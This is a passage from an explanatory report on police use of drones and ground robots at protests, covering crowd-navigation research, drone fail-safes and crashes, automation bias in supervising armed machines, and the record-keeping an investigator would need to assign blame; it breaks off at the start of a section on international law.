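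The case for these drones is much stronger than the case for gassing a march. A school shooter is trying to kill people, police may be minutes away, and pepper spray is far less dangerous to bystanders than gunfire. But some of the difficulties are the same. Pupils would be running through narrow corridors, some of them towards the drone, and pepper spray lingers indoors. The pilot would have to tell the attacker from a plain-clothes officer, or from a teacher who had taken the gun away, through a fast-moving camera. At these schools, a private company's employee controls the weapon from another state, an arrangement police have not yet used at protests.

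## Loss of navigation, radio link and physical control among people

A machine at a protest has to move without hurting people, whatever it carries. Ground robots tend to get stuck in crowds, while the greater danger with drones is that they fall on people. The evidence on ground robots comes mostly from simulations and from trials in places such as cafeterias and stations. The evidence on drones comes mostly from accidents, few of which happened at protests.

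### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, a robot's route-planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or swerves, even though a safe path usually exists.

A conventional planner predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds and looks for a route that avoids all those places. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so the area to avoid around each person grows. If people stand at random, with ρ people per square metre, and the robot's centre must stay a distance r from each of them, the share of the ground that remains open is roughly

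open share = exp(−ρπr²)

Suppose a robot and a person touch when their centres are 0.65 metres apart, and the planner adds half a metre of uncertainty for each second it looks ahead.

| People per square metre | Open now | Open 1 second ahead | Open 2 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 66% | 43% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.5% | Practically none | Practically none |

At one person per square metre, the planner can find almost no free position for the robot two seconds ahead. At four per square metre, which a packed rally can reach, the robot barely has room to stay where it is.

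More accurate predictions would shrink these areas but would not solve the problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a planner given everyone's exact path could still fail when people walk shoulder to shoulder. It would treat the row as a solid moving obstacle and send the robot around it, although the people would have parted to let the robot through. In one cafeteria run, the robot swerved so far to make way for people that it hit a wall.

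Dense crowds can also make a robot lose track of its position. Many robots locate themselves by matching fixed landmarks to a map, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how pedestrians can hide all of these landmarks.

### Why modelling mutual avoidance helps

People get through crowds because they make room for one another, and Trautman built this into his planner. It evaluates combinations of possible paths for the robot and everyone nearby, and gives a low probability to any combination that brings two of them too close together. The robot follows its path from a likely combination, which can lead through a gap that is closed now but should open as the robot approaches.

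He tested the idea in 488 robot runs through a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At close to one person per square metre, the best planner that modelled cooperation between people and the robot did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

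The dining hall was easier to navigate than a protest would be. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, giving the robot a better view of the crowd than its own sensors could. The diners were also there to eat and had no reason to stop the robot.

### Results from recent simulations

Newer planners mostly learn by trial and error in simulated crowds. *TASC* (Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) trained one for a commercial service robot and tested it in 30,000 simulated trips across a 100-square-metre room. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) used a room of only 9 square metres with much denser crowds, and compared its planner with several older ones. These included ORCA, a set of geometric rules in which each party does half the dodging, and SARL, a learned planner. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without hitting anyone.

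| Planner | Sparsest crowd tested | Success | Densest crowd tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmir and colleagues | 5 people in 100 m² | 93.4% | 10 people in 100 m² | 78.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 people in 9 m² | 96.2% | 21 people in 9 m² | 86.4% |
| ORCA | 11 people in 9 m² | 95.2% | 21 people in 9 m² | 74.8% |
| SARL | 11 people in 9 m² | 47.0% | 21 people in 9 m² | 9.8% |

Every planner succeeded less often as crowd density rose, but the two studies' results are not directly comparable. Trips in the small room were short. In the larger room, the robot could not reverse or sidestep, and the simulated pedestrians steered around it but never slowed down for it. That robot collided with pedestrians on 4.5 per cent of trips with five people and 17.4 per cent with ten.

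Good results in sparse crowds are a poor guide to results in dense ones. SARL scored perfectly in its original test with five pedestrians. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a harder task, in which a robot has to stay beside a particular person. Its success rate fell from 81 per cent with five pedestrians to 65 with ten, 33 with 15 and 26 with 20.

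The decline can also be sudden. Zhang and colleagues trained their planner with 11 to 16 pedestrians and limited how many neighbours it took into account. When they removed that limit, the planner succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time with 15 people, but only 25.4 per cent with 17 and 2 per cent with 21. This was a severe case of distribution shift, because the extra people filled inputs that had always been empty during training. Testers who stopped at 15 people would have missed it.

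Some planners keep a robot moving by letting it pass closer to people. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a simulated factory robot kept about a metre from everyone when there was roughly one person per 120 square metres. At a few times that density, still far sparser than a protest, it could no longer find routes that stayed 1.2 metres from people, so it passed closer to them to keep moving. That is reasonable for a service robot, but an armed robot that brushes past people could easily look as if it is attacking them.

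Stopping isn't always safe either. Malmir and colleagues added a rule that halted the robot whenever a collision might be less than two seconds away. With ten pedestrians, collisions rose from 17.4 to 30.9 per cent of trips because the pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. Real people would usually walk around it, and the researchers think a temporary stop is the safer failure among them. But in a moving march, people at the back can push those in front into a stopped machine they would otherwise have avoided.

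### People who block the machine

A navigation planner that expects people to make room for a robot does worse when they don't. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, simulated a robot among 20 pedestrians and varied how many of them adjusted their paths for it. When half did, ORCA, a planner that expects this cooperation, succeeded in 84.8 per cent of trips and collided in 7.2 per cent. When none did, its success rate fell to 66.4 per cent and its collision rate rose to 24.4 per cent. The researchers' own planner, which estimates who is cooperating and keeps further away from those who aren't, did better, but its collision rate still rose from 2.8 to 11.6 per cent.

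These simulated pedestrians only ignored the robot. A protester who wants to stop it can step into whichever gap it heads for, so correctly predicting that the gap will open doesn't help. A few people standing close together could hold a robot in place for as long as they liked if its software forbade contact. If the software allowed it to push, the robot would be using force on them, and someone would have to decide whether that was justified.

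Trials with real people have included some mild obstruction. In a test of *NavG* (2025), a pedestrian in a lobby deliberately stopped, and the robot halted and tried to back away. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026), people in an outdoor gym often blocked the robot, and it turned to let them pass. The robot in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) reached its goal among six uncooperative pedestrians without colliding or freezing. So today's robots can cope with a few people getting in their way in open space, but none of these people were working together to trap the robot. A blockade would rely on the robot giving way, as it did in the lobby and the gym.

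### The Los Angeles taxis

Unarmed autonomous vehicles have been damaged during unrest. On 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people vandalised several Waymo robotaxis and set them on fire. SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations in parts of LA* (2025) reported at least five. 404 Media could not confirm the number but described cars with punctured tyres and slogans sprayed on their sides.

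According to a company spokesman quoted by Fortune (2025), passengers had left the cars before the vandalism, and no riders or employees were harmed. heise online's *Vandalism* reported that the company believed the cars happened to be there and that nobody had singled them out. But the cars were easy to notice because they had no driver and had sensors sticking out of the roof and sides (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025).

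A driverless car designed not to hit people cannot leave once they surround it. This protects pedestrians, which is surely the right priority, but leaves the car open to attack. A human driver might turn around several streets earlier after seeing smoke or hearing shouting, although human drivers also get trapped in riots.

Waymo removed its cars from downtown Los Angeles, stopped service there and temporarily disabled their ability to drive into the area, while continuing to operate elsewhere in the city. It also restricted service in San Francisco ahead of expected demonstrations. People imposed these geographic limits after the attack, and they worked because a taxi company could do without service in those areas. Police would send a robot to a protest because of the unrest, so keeping it away would defeat its purpose.

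The burning cars then endangered people nearby. Fire can set off a chain reaction in a lithium-ion battery, and Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025) reports temperatures above 1,000 degrees Celsius and the release of hydrogen fluoride, which damages the lungs. Los Angeles police warned people to stay away from the wrecks. Police drones and ground robots usually have much smaller lithium batteries, but people in a packed crowd might be unable to get away from even a small fire.

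### When a drone loses its link or its position

Drones fly over the people who would block a ground robot, and their main danger comes from faults. Most have fail-safes, which are automatic responses to a fault, such as hovering, landing or returning to base. Designers can usually assume there is empty ground nearby, but over a protest there may be none.

When a drone loses its radio link, it typically hovers for a short time and then flies back to its launch point or lands. If it lands in place, it comes down on the people below, who may have no room to move aside. Flying back takes it over many more people, since a 300-metre flight over a crowd with two people per square metre passes above about 600 people in a strip one metre wide.

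If only the link has failed, returning is probably safer, because something else would have to go wrong before the drone hurt anyone. If the drone is also losing power, every extra second over the crowd adds risk. The best response therefore depends on the fault, and a drone may have several at once.

During a police operation in Poole, on the English coast, on 19 November 2020, a drone drifted out of sight and lost contact with its pilot. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, found that the wind at 400 feet was stronger than forecast and beyond what the drone could handle. One of the drone's two batteries had also disconnected soon after take-off, which limited its speed, according to CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract*. A drone that is slower than the wind cannot fly back against it, so a return-to-base fail-safe would have been little use. When its battery ran low, the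 drone began to land automatically, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a balcony. The automatic landing worked as designed, but it could not ensure that the drone came down somewhere clear.

The nearest recorded case to a drone losing its radio link over a protest is the Los Angeles police drone that lost its connection during the World Series celebrations. The crowd's phones reportedly caused the loss, unlike in Poole, where the crowd played no part. A crowd carrying phones can therefore make a drone more likely to fall, and the people in that crowd are at the greatest risk if it does.

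Satellite-navigation interference is harder to assess. Jamming can come from someone who wants to disable the drone or from security forces trying to stop other drones, and tall buildings can reflect and distort the signals. A drone that loses its satellite position may hold its height but drift with the wind, and it may be unable to return to base. Many models then use a downward-facing camera to hold their position. Over a march, the camera's view would be mostly moving heads, and the drone might drift with them. This is an inference from how such cameras work, and it would be fairly easy to test over a staged crowd.

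A drone with a low battery normally flies back or, if it starts back too late, lands wherever it is. Landing this way is dangerous over a crowd because the drone may no longer have the power to look for a better place. A pilot with a working link can often steer the descent towards a roof or an empty side street. Leaving earlier helps more, but it shortens flights that already last only about half an hour.

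### Motor failure and collisions

Motor failure leaves the least time to act. A drone with four rotors usually cannot stay level after losing one, so it spins and falls. Models with six or eight rotors can often keep flying long enough to land. A drone that cannot keep flying needs a parachute, which takes some height to open and then drifts with the wind.

British police had several such failures in 2019, all with the same model, the DJI Matrice 210:

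- Near Manchester in January, a drone returning from a search spiralled into a stream. The AAIB traced the crash to an error in one of the four motors.
- In Leicester in March, a drone on a training flight lost power through motor failure, the AAIB found. It had been at about 300 feet. According to Police Professional's *Crash warning issued over police drones*, it narrowly missed members of the public as the pilot shouted a warning.
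- In Norfolk in June, the pilot suspected a motor or its speed controller and had one second's warning, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Incident DJI Matrice 210 Unregistered, Tuesday 11 June 2019*. He thought that restrictions on flying in congested areas should return.

The causes given for the Manchester and Leicester crashes are official findings, while the Norfolk one is the pilot's opinion. Three crashes of one old model don't establish a failure rate for today's drones, but they show that a trained police pilot may be unable to do anything except shout. Without air resistance, a fall from 300 feet takes a little over four seconds. That is long enough for a person on an open pavement to move if they hear the warning and look up in time, but a person in the middle of a chanting crowd might not hear it or look up.

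Collisions are the other common kind of crash. Many drones have sensors that stop them in front of obstacles, but thin wires are hard to detect. On 2 August 2025, a Kent Police drone searching for an assault suspect in Sheerness hit an overhead cable, fell and seriously injured a child's hand. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that nobody had identified the cable as a hazard during the rapid deployment, according to the drone industry site DroneXL (2026). DroneXL criticised the AAIB for only recording the case instead of fully investigating it. According to Newswav's *Senior police officer investigated after drone crash injures child*, the police watchdog opened its own inquiry and served a special inspector with a misconduct notice, which is not a finding of guilt.

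The Kent crash happened away from any gathering, but its cause could easily recur at one. Police send drones to protests at short notice, and city streets have many cables, lamp posts and flagpoles. Banners and balloons can also appear in places that were clear when the pilot checked the route.

### Crashes at gatherings

The best-documented injuries from drones falling into crowds involve civilian aircraft. At a music festival in Barcarès, France, in 2019, a filming drone went out of control and dived into the crowd, injuring three people, according to the French accident investigator (BEA, 2021). *Out-of-Control Drone* (Werfelman, 2021) describes the findings in English.

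In Boston in October 2024, a drone filming a concert before a basketball game hit a light pole and fell among spectators. CBS News reported that a police spokesperson first said three people were injured, while the later police report said two. One man was bleeding heavily from his hand. The operator had been trying to fly between two trees, which was the likely immediate cause of the crash.

Two months later, several drones in a light show in Orlando, Florida, collided and fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reported that the show had a federal permit and that thousands of people were watching. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, confirms the loss of control and the serious injury. Preliminary reports describe what happened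 and normally leave the cause for later.

None of these crowds was hostile, and the organisers knew where people would be. Police at a protest often don't know how many people will come or which way they will go. But police drones usually fly alone and don't need to perform tricks overhead, so the light show in particular is a weak guide to their risk.

Confirmed crashes of police drones at gatherings are much rarer in the public record, and accounts of them depend on interested parties. For example, the explanation for the World Series crash comes from the department that flew the drone. The cause of the crash at the earlier student protest in Tirana is unclear because news accounts conflict and no investigator seems to have published a finding.

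### Interference by protesters

Protesters have also used objects and light against drones. Indian media reported that farmers at Shambhu flew kites to obstruct tear gas drones in February 2024. Videos from Santiago, Chile, in November 2019 appear to show a police drone coming down while many people point lasers at it. The videos clearly show people using lasers, but they don't prove that the light caused the descent. Protesters reportedly brought down at least one tear gas drone at the anti-government protest in Tirana on 28 November 2026, which was separate from the student protest.

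People under a gas drone have reason to want it gone, and police who fly a drone low over an angry crowd should expect some people to try to bring it down. The chance of a crash therefore depends partly on how the crowd regards the drone, which fault rates from ordinary patrols would not reflect. A drone brought down over a crowd can injure other protesters, and lasers aimed at it can damage the eyes of pilots in passing aircraft and of anyone else in the beam.

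### US limits on injury from a falling drone

American rules deal with this danger by limiting how badly a falling drone could hurt someone. They set three categories for flying small drones without an airworthiness certificate over people. One covers drones that weigh no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams). The other two have energy limits of about 15 and 34 joules, which a dropped tear gas grenade can exceed.

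All three also prohibit exposed rotor blades that could cut skin. An energy limit alone would not prevent hand injuries like those in Kent and Boston.

The rules express both energy limits as an impact from a rigid object, a comparison drawn from research on head and neck injuries. ASSURE, an FAA-funded group of universities, dropped drones and solid objects onto crash-test dummies. The drones bent and broke, so they transferred less of their energy than wood or metal of the same weight. A drone can therefore carry more than 15 joules and still meet the lower limit. The maker has to demonstrate how much more, which depends on the drone's design. The dummies represent an average adult better than a child or a frail person, so the limit may protect children and frail people in a crowd less well.

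Even with this allowance, most police drones would far exceed the limit in a free fall. A 2-kilogram drone that falls from 60 metres lands with about 1,180 joules if air resistance is ignored, nearly 80 times the lower limit of 15 joules. To stay within that limit, it would have to land at no more than about 3.9 metres per second. A parachute can therefore make such a flight acceptable if it opens in time.

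The limits are also based on the assumption that drones fail by accident. A parachute that works well in tests after a motor failure may tangle if a kite line brings the drone down.

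## What a human supervisor can and cannot correct

A person supervising an armed machine at a protest can have one of two jobs. An approver must agree to each use of force before it happens. An interrupter can only stop force the machine has already selected, which goes ahead unless the interrupter acts. Military writers often call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A weapon with only an interrupter is still an autonomous weapon system, because it can fire without further human input.

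The difference matters most when the radio link drops or the supervisor is looking at another screen. A machine that needs approval will then hold its fire, while one that fires unless interrupted may shoot. Both arrangements remain hypothetical at protests when software chooses the targets, so the evidence on supervision comes from experiments, mostly about war, and from police work away from crowds.

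### What both jobs require

Many states want a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control, which means that people have enough understanding, time and power to decide whether, when and against whom force is used. Either kind of supervisor needs five things, and a crowd makes each harder to provide.

- A view of the scene, including what happened just before the alert. In a packed crowd, bodies hide hands and faces, and smoke or gas can hide everything else.
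- Knowledge of the system's errors. A supervisor who knows that the software mistakes umbrellas for rifles can check for umbrellas, but error rates measured on open ground may be far too low for a march.
- Time to look, think and answer. Crowds can produce several alerts at once, and people keep moving while the supervisor decides.
- Authority to refuse. An operator must be able to say no to a commander without being punished, which is hard while stones are hitting colleagues in the street.
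- A working stop command. Thousands of phones can overload the network that carries it, and no command can recall a canister that is already falling.

An approver can manage without the stop command until the moment of approval, but an interrupter has no other way to prevent force.

The order to stop also has to reach everyone acting on the alarm. In the Baltimore County case, armed police came to the school even though reviewers had cancelled the alert.

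### Random advice from a robot

Even a supervisor who has all of this may defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubts. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured this bias by giving people advice from a robot. The people did not know that the advice was random.

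Each participant flew 12 simulated drone missions. In each mission, eight aerial pictures of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had shown. The robot agreed with half of the answers and disagreed with the rest, regardless of whether they were correct. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

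In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 American adults took part online with one of three virtual robots.

| Result | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Firing decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
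| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people changed their answers at most about 2 per cent of the time. Its appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box, online participants reversed 65.1 per cent of the answers it disputed.

The reversal rates include cases in which the person was wrong at first and the robot happened to be right. Holbrook and colleagues do not report what share of correct answers people gave up. For the students, the share is about 53 per cent, assuming their first answers were as accurate in disputed missions as overall. The online figures don't fit that assumption, so they give no reliable estimate. The drop in accuracy applies only to disputed missions, which were half the total, so the robot lowered the students' overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

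Participants who reversed an answer had an average initial confidence in it of about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. This is worrying for protests, where supervisors would often be unsure. More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

The task was very different from watching a crowd. Participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished, so they could not check the robot's answer, while a drone operator can replay the video. They also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not find out that the robot was useless. Both features probably increased deference. But participants had unlimited time and committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, while an operator at a protest would have less time and would usually see the alert first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing police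 and soldiers, and making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice.

### Later studies of soldiers and police

Some newer experiments suggest that soldiers are more sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

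Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the study's adjusted estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets had volunteered for the study, and the researchers tested them in 2025 and the civilians in 2022.

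Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. If a police operator relied on a supplier's claims in the same way, the operator's trust would be well calibrated only to the extent that those claims were true.

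Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals come to about 2.2 trials per person, which is what one would expect if they had counted all the easier trials with AI advice. In many of the supposed rejections, people may therefore have already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

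Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study.

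The experiment mainly shows that people trusted the machine less than they trusted an officer. Someone who approves fewer strikes when a machine recommends them can still fail to notice when its advice is wrong. Distrust also would not always prevent harm. Kahn and colleagues note that the combat system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

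Two smaller studies suggest that people distrust AI systems. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, participants doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But people may not notice or admit that they deferred. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations of lethal decisions in which people may have given an AI system's data no weight. This result is tentative, because the researchers had recommended tighter controls after the pilot study.

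The police evidence comes more from cases than experiments, and it shows that more time alone does not guarantee a proper check. Policing Insight describes how police arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, at gunpoint after face recognition software wrongly linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent months in jail before her release in December 2025. The officers faced no crowd and had far longer than a few seconds to check the match. Such cases can't show how often police accept wrong matches, because a correctly rejected match rarely makes the news.

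These findings are compatible because the tasks differed. Holbrook's participants were unsure and had nothing to check, while the Israeli personnel weighed an explicit warning about civilian deaths. A protest supervisor might distrust a recommendation to use gas but accept the "armed" label that led to it without much thought. No published experiment seems to have tested police supervising armed drones over a crowd.

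### A time budget

Skydio's *Two operators fly 8 drones at once* describes a demonstration, without a crowd, in which two former police officers used eight drones to answer reports of a suspicious person, a stolen car and a burglary.

If each operator has four drones over a protest and each drone raises an alert every 30 seconds, the operator has 7.5 seconds for each alert. The alert rate is an assumption, since no police force has published one. The table gives the time available at other rates.

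| Drones per operator | One alert per drone every 60 s | Every 30 s | Every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 s | 30 s | 10 s |
| 2 | 30 s | 15 s | 5 s |
| 4 | 15 s | 7.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 8 | 7.5 s | 3.75 s | 1.25 s |

The operator has 7.5 seconds to work out which drone raised the alert, find the person in the picture, judge what they are doing and respond. If finding the right street and person takes 3 seconds, 4.5 seconds remain to judge and respond. Kahn's participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a single aircraft from features they had practised recognising.

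The average also hides the effect of bunching. If alerts arrive at random, every 7.5 seconds on average, and each takes s seconds to review, the average wait before the operator opens an alert is

wait = u × s ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

where u = s ÷ 7.5 is the share of the operator's time spent on reviews. With 5-second reviews, the average wait is 5 seconds. It rises to 12 seconds with 6-second reviews and to 49 seconds with 7-second reviews. An operator who wants one or two more seconds to think therefore adds much more than that to the queue. At a protest, bunching would probably be worse than random, because one firework could set off alerts on all four drones at once.

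When each review takes 6 seconds, the decision comes an average of 18 seconds after the alert. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 27 metres in that time, so an approver may be agreeing to force against someone who has left the area shown in the image. An interrupter is in a worse position, because a machine that fires 10 seconds after an alert unless stopped will often fire before the operator has looked.

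If each review takes 10 seconds, the operator cannot keep up. After ten minutes, 80 alerts have arrived and the operator has reviewed 60, so a new alert waits more than three minutes. When the operator must approve force before it is used, a backlog delays it. The delay may leave a victim without help, but it keeps mistaken alerts from hurting anyone unless the operator clears the backlog by approving everything.

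Giving each operator one drone, as the standard American waiver for police drones requires, would allow 30 seconds per alert in this example. A stricter alarm threshold would also save time, but the software would miss more real threats. Better software could cut false alarms, though it may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of experiments which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

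### What the alerts leave out

The calculation covers only events that the software flags. The Modern War Institute describes errors of omission, in which overloaded staff fail to act because the system recommended nothing. The aircraft experiment could not measure these errors because people could only correct an answer after receiving advice. Over a protest, an operator busy with four drones might never notice a marcher being beaten in a corner of the picture that the software had not flagged.

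War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when software sorts information before military commanders see it, some options disappear before anyone knows there was a choice. If an alert offers only "release gas" and "dismiss", for example, the operator may not think of sending a medic or moving the police line back. An alert that first described the scene plainly and left the response open would reduce this problem, but it would take longer to answer.

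### Supervising from a distance

Distance makes the view harder to interpret. At a density of two people per square metre, a camera zoomed in on an area 10 metres by 6 shows about 120 people, or 1.2 per cent of a crowd of 10,000. The operator may see someone holding a stone but not see that the person is responding to an attack from outside the frame. Zooming out shows the attack but may make the stone too small to see.

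Transmission delay slows a stop command twice, because the picture takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to reach the drone. If each takes half a second and the operator reacts in one second, the drone stops two seconds after the event that should have stopped it. A tear gas grenade dropped from 20 metres would have reached the ground by then. These delays are illustrative. A good link may be much faster, but an overloaded mobile network could be slower or fail altogether.

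An operator in a control room is not afraid of being hit, which should make it easier to wait. The Israeli experiments offer some indirect support for this, since participants, who were in no danger, became more cautious about a machine's advice when many civilians were at risk. But the experiments did not compare people near a target with people far away, so they can't show that distance caused the caution. In police work, the Berkeley study of camera drones found no evidence that officers used less force.

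The psychologist Stanley Milgram found evidence in the early 1960s that people are more willing to harm someone at a distance. In his obedience experiments at Yale, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the stranger was out of sight in another room, 65 per cent of participants continued to the highest level, compared with 40 per cent when he was in the same room. A drone operator following a commander's order is in a somewhat similar position, though a zoom camera can show the victim's face.

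Seeing the victim can also distress operators. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) mentions that military drone pilots often suffer emotionally from killing people at long range, so distance does not make operators indifferent. But their distress after an attack does not show that they were restrained beforehand, and their reactions to killing in war are a poor guide to how a police officer feels about dropping gas.

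Stress may also affect how much operators rely on the machine. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people in demanding situations, including police work, may be especially prone to trust the machine. The task in their study was difficult but not particularly stressful, so they did not test this.

### The Dutch robot dog

Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, asked soldiers what they would need to stay in control of robots. The researchers designed an imaginary mission for unarmed, dog-shaped robots similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with the abilities they expected robots to have in about eight years. After an explosion in a block of flats, one team searches for victims while another gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

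Eight soldiers tried the mission in virtual reality, walking through it on a treadmill. In the scenarios, robots worked in and out of sight, searched a house, helped assess casualties, and operated after the network connection failed. A week later, the soldiers returned to discuss which values mattered in the mission and how to balance them.

Some soldiers said human control was important but should not mean approving many of the robot's actions, because that would add too much work. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They had difficulty telling whether a robot in front of them was friendly or hostile. They wanted people to stay responsible for assessing casualties, partly because a robot with its camera 70 centimetres above the ground could miss things a standing person would see.

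The study distinguishes prior control, where people make decisions before the mission, from real-time control, where they make them during it. For example, a person can decide beforehand that a surveillance drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule. Alternatively, a person can take over when civilians appear and choose the height. Deciding beforehand leaves more time to think, but a person who decides during the mission has better information. The researchers recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance while keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute.

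Before a protest, commanders could ban drones from releasing gas over a hospital entrance or a crowd with no way out. The operator would then have fewer decisions to make during the protest, but someone would still have to notice if a barricade had since closed the last exit.

The study is useful for learning what operators want, but it can't show which design works. It included only eight soldiers, and the researchers asked about their experience of control but didn't measure whether they caught the robots' mistakes. The robots were also unarmed, and the mission was a rescue, not a confrontation with a crowd.

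### Who is at fault

A supervisor without enough time or information can end up taking the blame for a badly designed system, having formally made the decision without real control over it. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe this using M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Responsibility can easily move up the chain of command. An article in JUSTICE states the Israeli army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Early reports suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from Lavender, a system that searches databases for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If so, an investigator who examined only the operators would miss the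 most important decision, which was the commanders' choice of those levels. Kahn and colleagues add that when procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error lies with the senior officers who set the procedures.

If a gas canister hits a peaceful marcher three seconds after an operator approved the drop, the operator may have been careless or may have had too heavy a workload to check more carefully. The table shows how other records would change the conclusion.

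| What the records show | Who is mainly at fault |
|---|---|
| The operator had one drone, a clear picture and no other alerts, and ignored a rule against gassing people who were leaving | Operator |
| The commander had assigned four drones to the operator, and a dozen alerts were waiting | Commander |
| The operator objected and the commander ordered the drop anyway | Commander, though the operator may share the blame if the order was plainly unlawful |
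| The software labelled a phone as a gun, and the manufacturer had hidden tests showing that this was common | Manufacturer |
| The operator sent a stop command in time, and the drone received it but released the canister | Manufacturer, unless poor maintenance caused the fault |

To tell these cases apart, the log must contain the alert, its score, the threshold and the software version. It must also keep the video as the operator saw it, with any delay or missing frames, because a sharper recording stored on the drone could make a reasonable mistake look reckless. The clocks on the drone and in the control room must be synchronized so that the log shows when the alert appeared, when the operator opened it, when each command was sent and when the drone received it. The log should also include the number of alerts waiting and any the operator dismissed, since a person who approved every alert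 that evening was probably not reviewing them properly.

An investigator also needs evidence from outside the machine, including the commander's orders and records of the operator's training and of who chose the threshold and the number of drones per operator. The manufacturer should have test results, warnings to customers and a list of recent software changes, which the investigator also needs. Even complete records cannot show what the operator was thinking, so the investigator would still have to interview people.

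The public records from Los Angeles fall well short of this, even for unarmed drones. They don't show which automatic functions were on, and the police did not answer The Intercept's question about who watches the video during demonstrations, according to IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests*. The department may keep better records internally, but the police and the manufacturer both have a stake in any investigation, so an independent body should receive a copy of the log before either can alter it.

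## International law on autonomous force at assemblies

Human rights law sets the standard for judging the force police use at a protest, because protesters, including the few who break the law, are members of the public whom the government has a duty to protect. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life, bans cruel and degrading treatment, and recognises a right of peaceful assembly. The United States, Israel, India and Albania have all ratified it.

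The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, allow soldiers to attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, and to cause some civilian deaths if these are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Police may do neither, and may use force only for a lawful policing purpose, such as stopping an attack or making an arrest. They also owe duties to the person they use force against.

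### Stones thrown from a peaceful march

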